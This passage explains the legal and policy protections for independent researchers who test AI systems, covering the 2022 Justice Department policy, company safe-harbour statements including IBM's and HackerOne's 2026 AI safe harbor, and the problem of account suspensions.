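Outside testers can have safe harbours too, usually a promise not to sue or prosecute them if they follow certain rules. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop charging people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Research on discrimination or toxic outputs doesn't clearly qualify under that policy.

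Company promises often have the same gap. IBM (2025) protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability" and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Someone who tested an IBM model for racial bias would have to argue, as NTIA did, that bias is a kind of security flaw. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that developers' policies often discouraged their work.

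HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, tried to fill the gap on 20 January 2026 by launching the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can use to authorise tests of their AI systems (HackerOne 2026). HackerOne offers it alongside a separate statement for traditional security research. A company that adopted only the security statement would still leave many AI testers without this authorisation.

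A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, although written permission makes it much harder to accuse a tester of unauthorised access. Immunity from lawsuits also doesn't guarantee that a researcher's account stays open, as supporters of the 2024 petition acknowledged. Developers have a reason to keep the power to suspend accounts, because a researcher and an attacker may type the same prompts. They could ask researchers to register in advance, but they would then be choosing their own testers. Some researchers avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own computers. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models for that reason, leaving less testing of the closed models behind the most popular chatbots.
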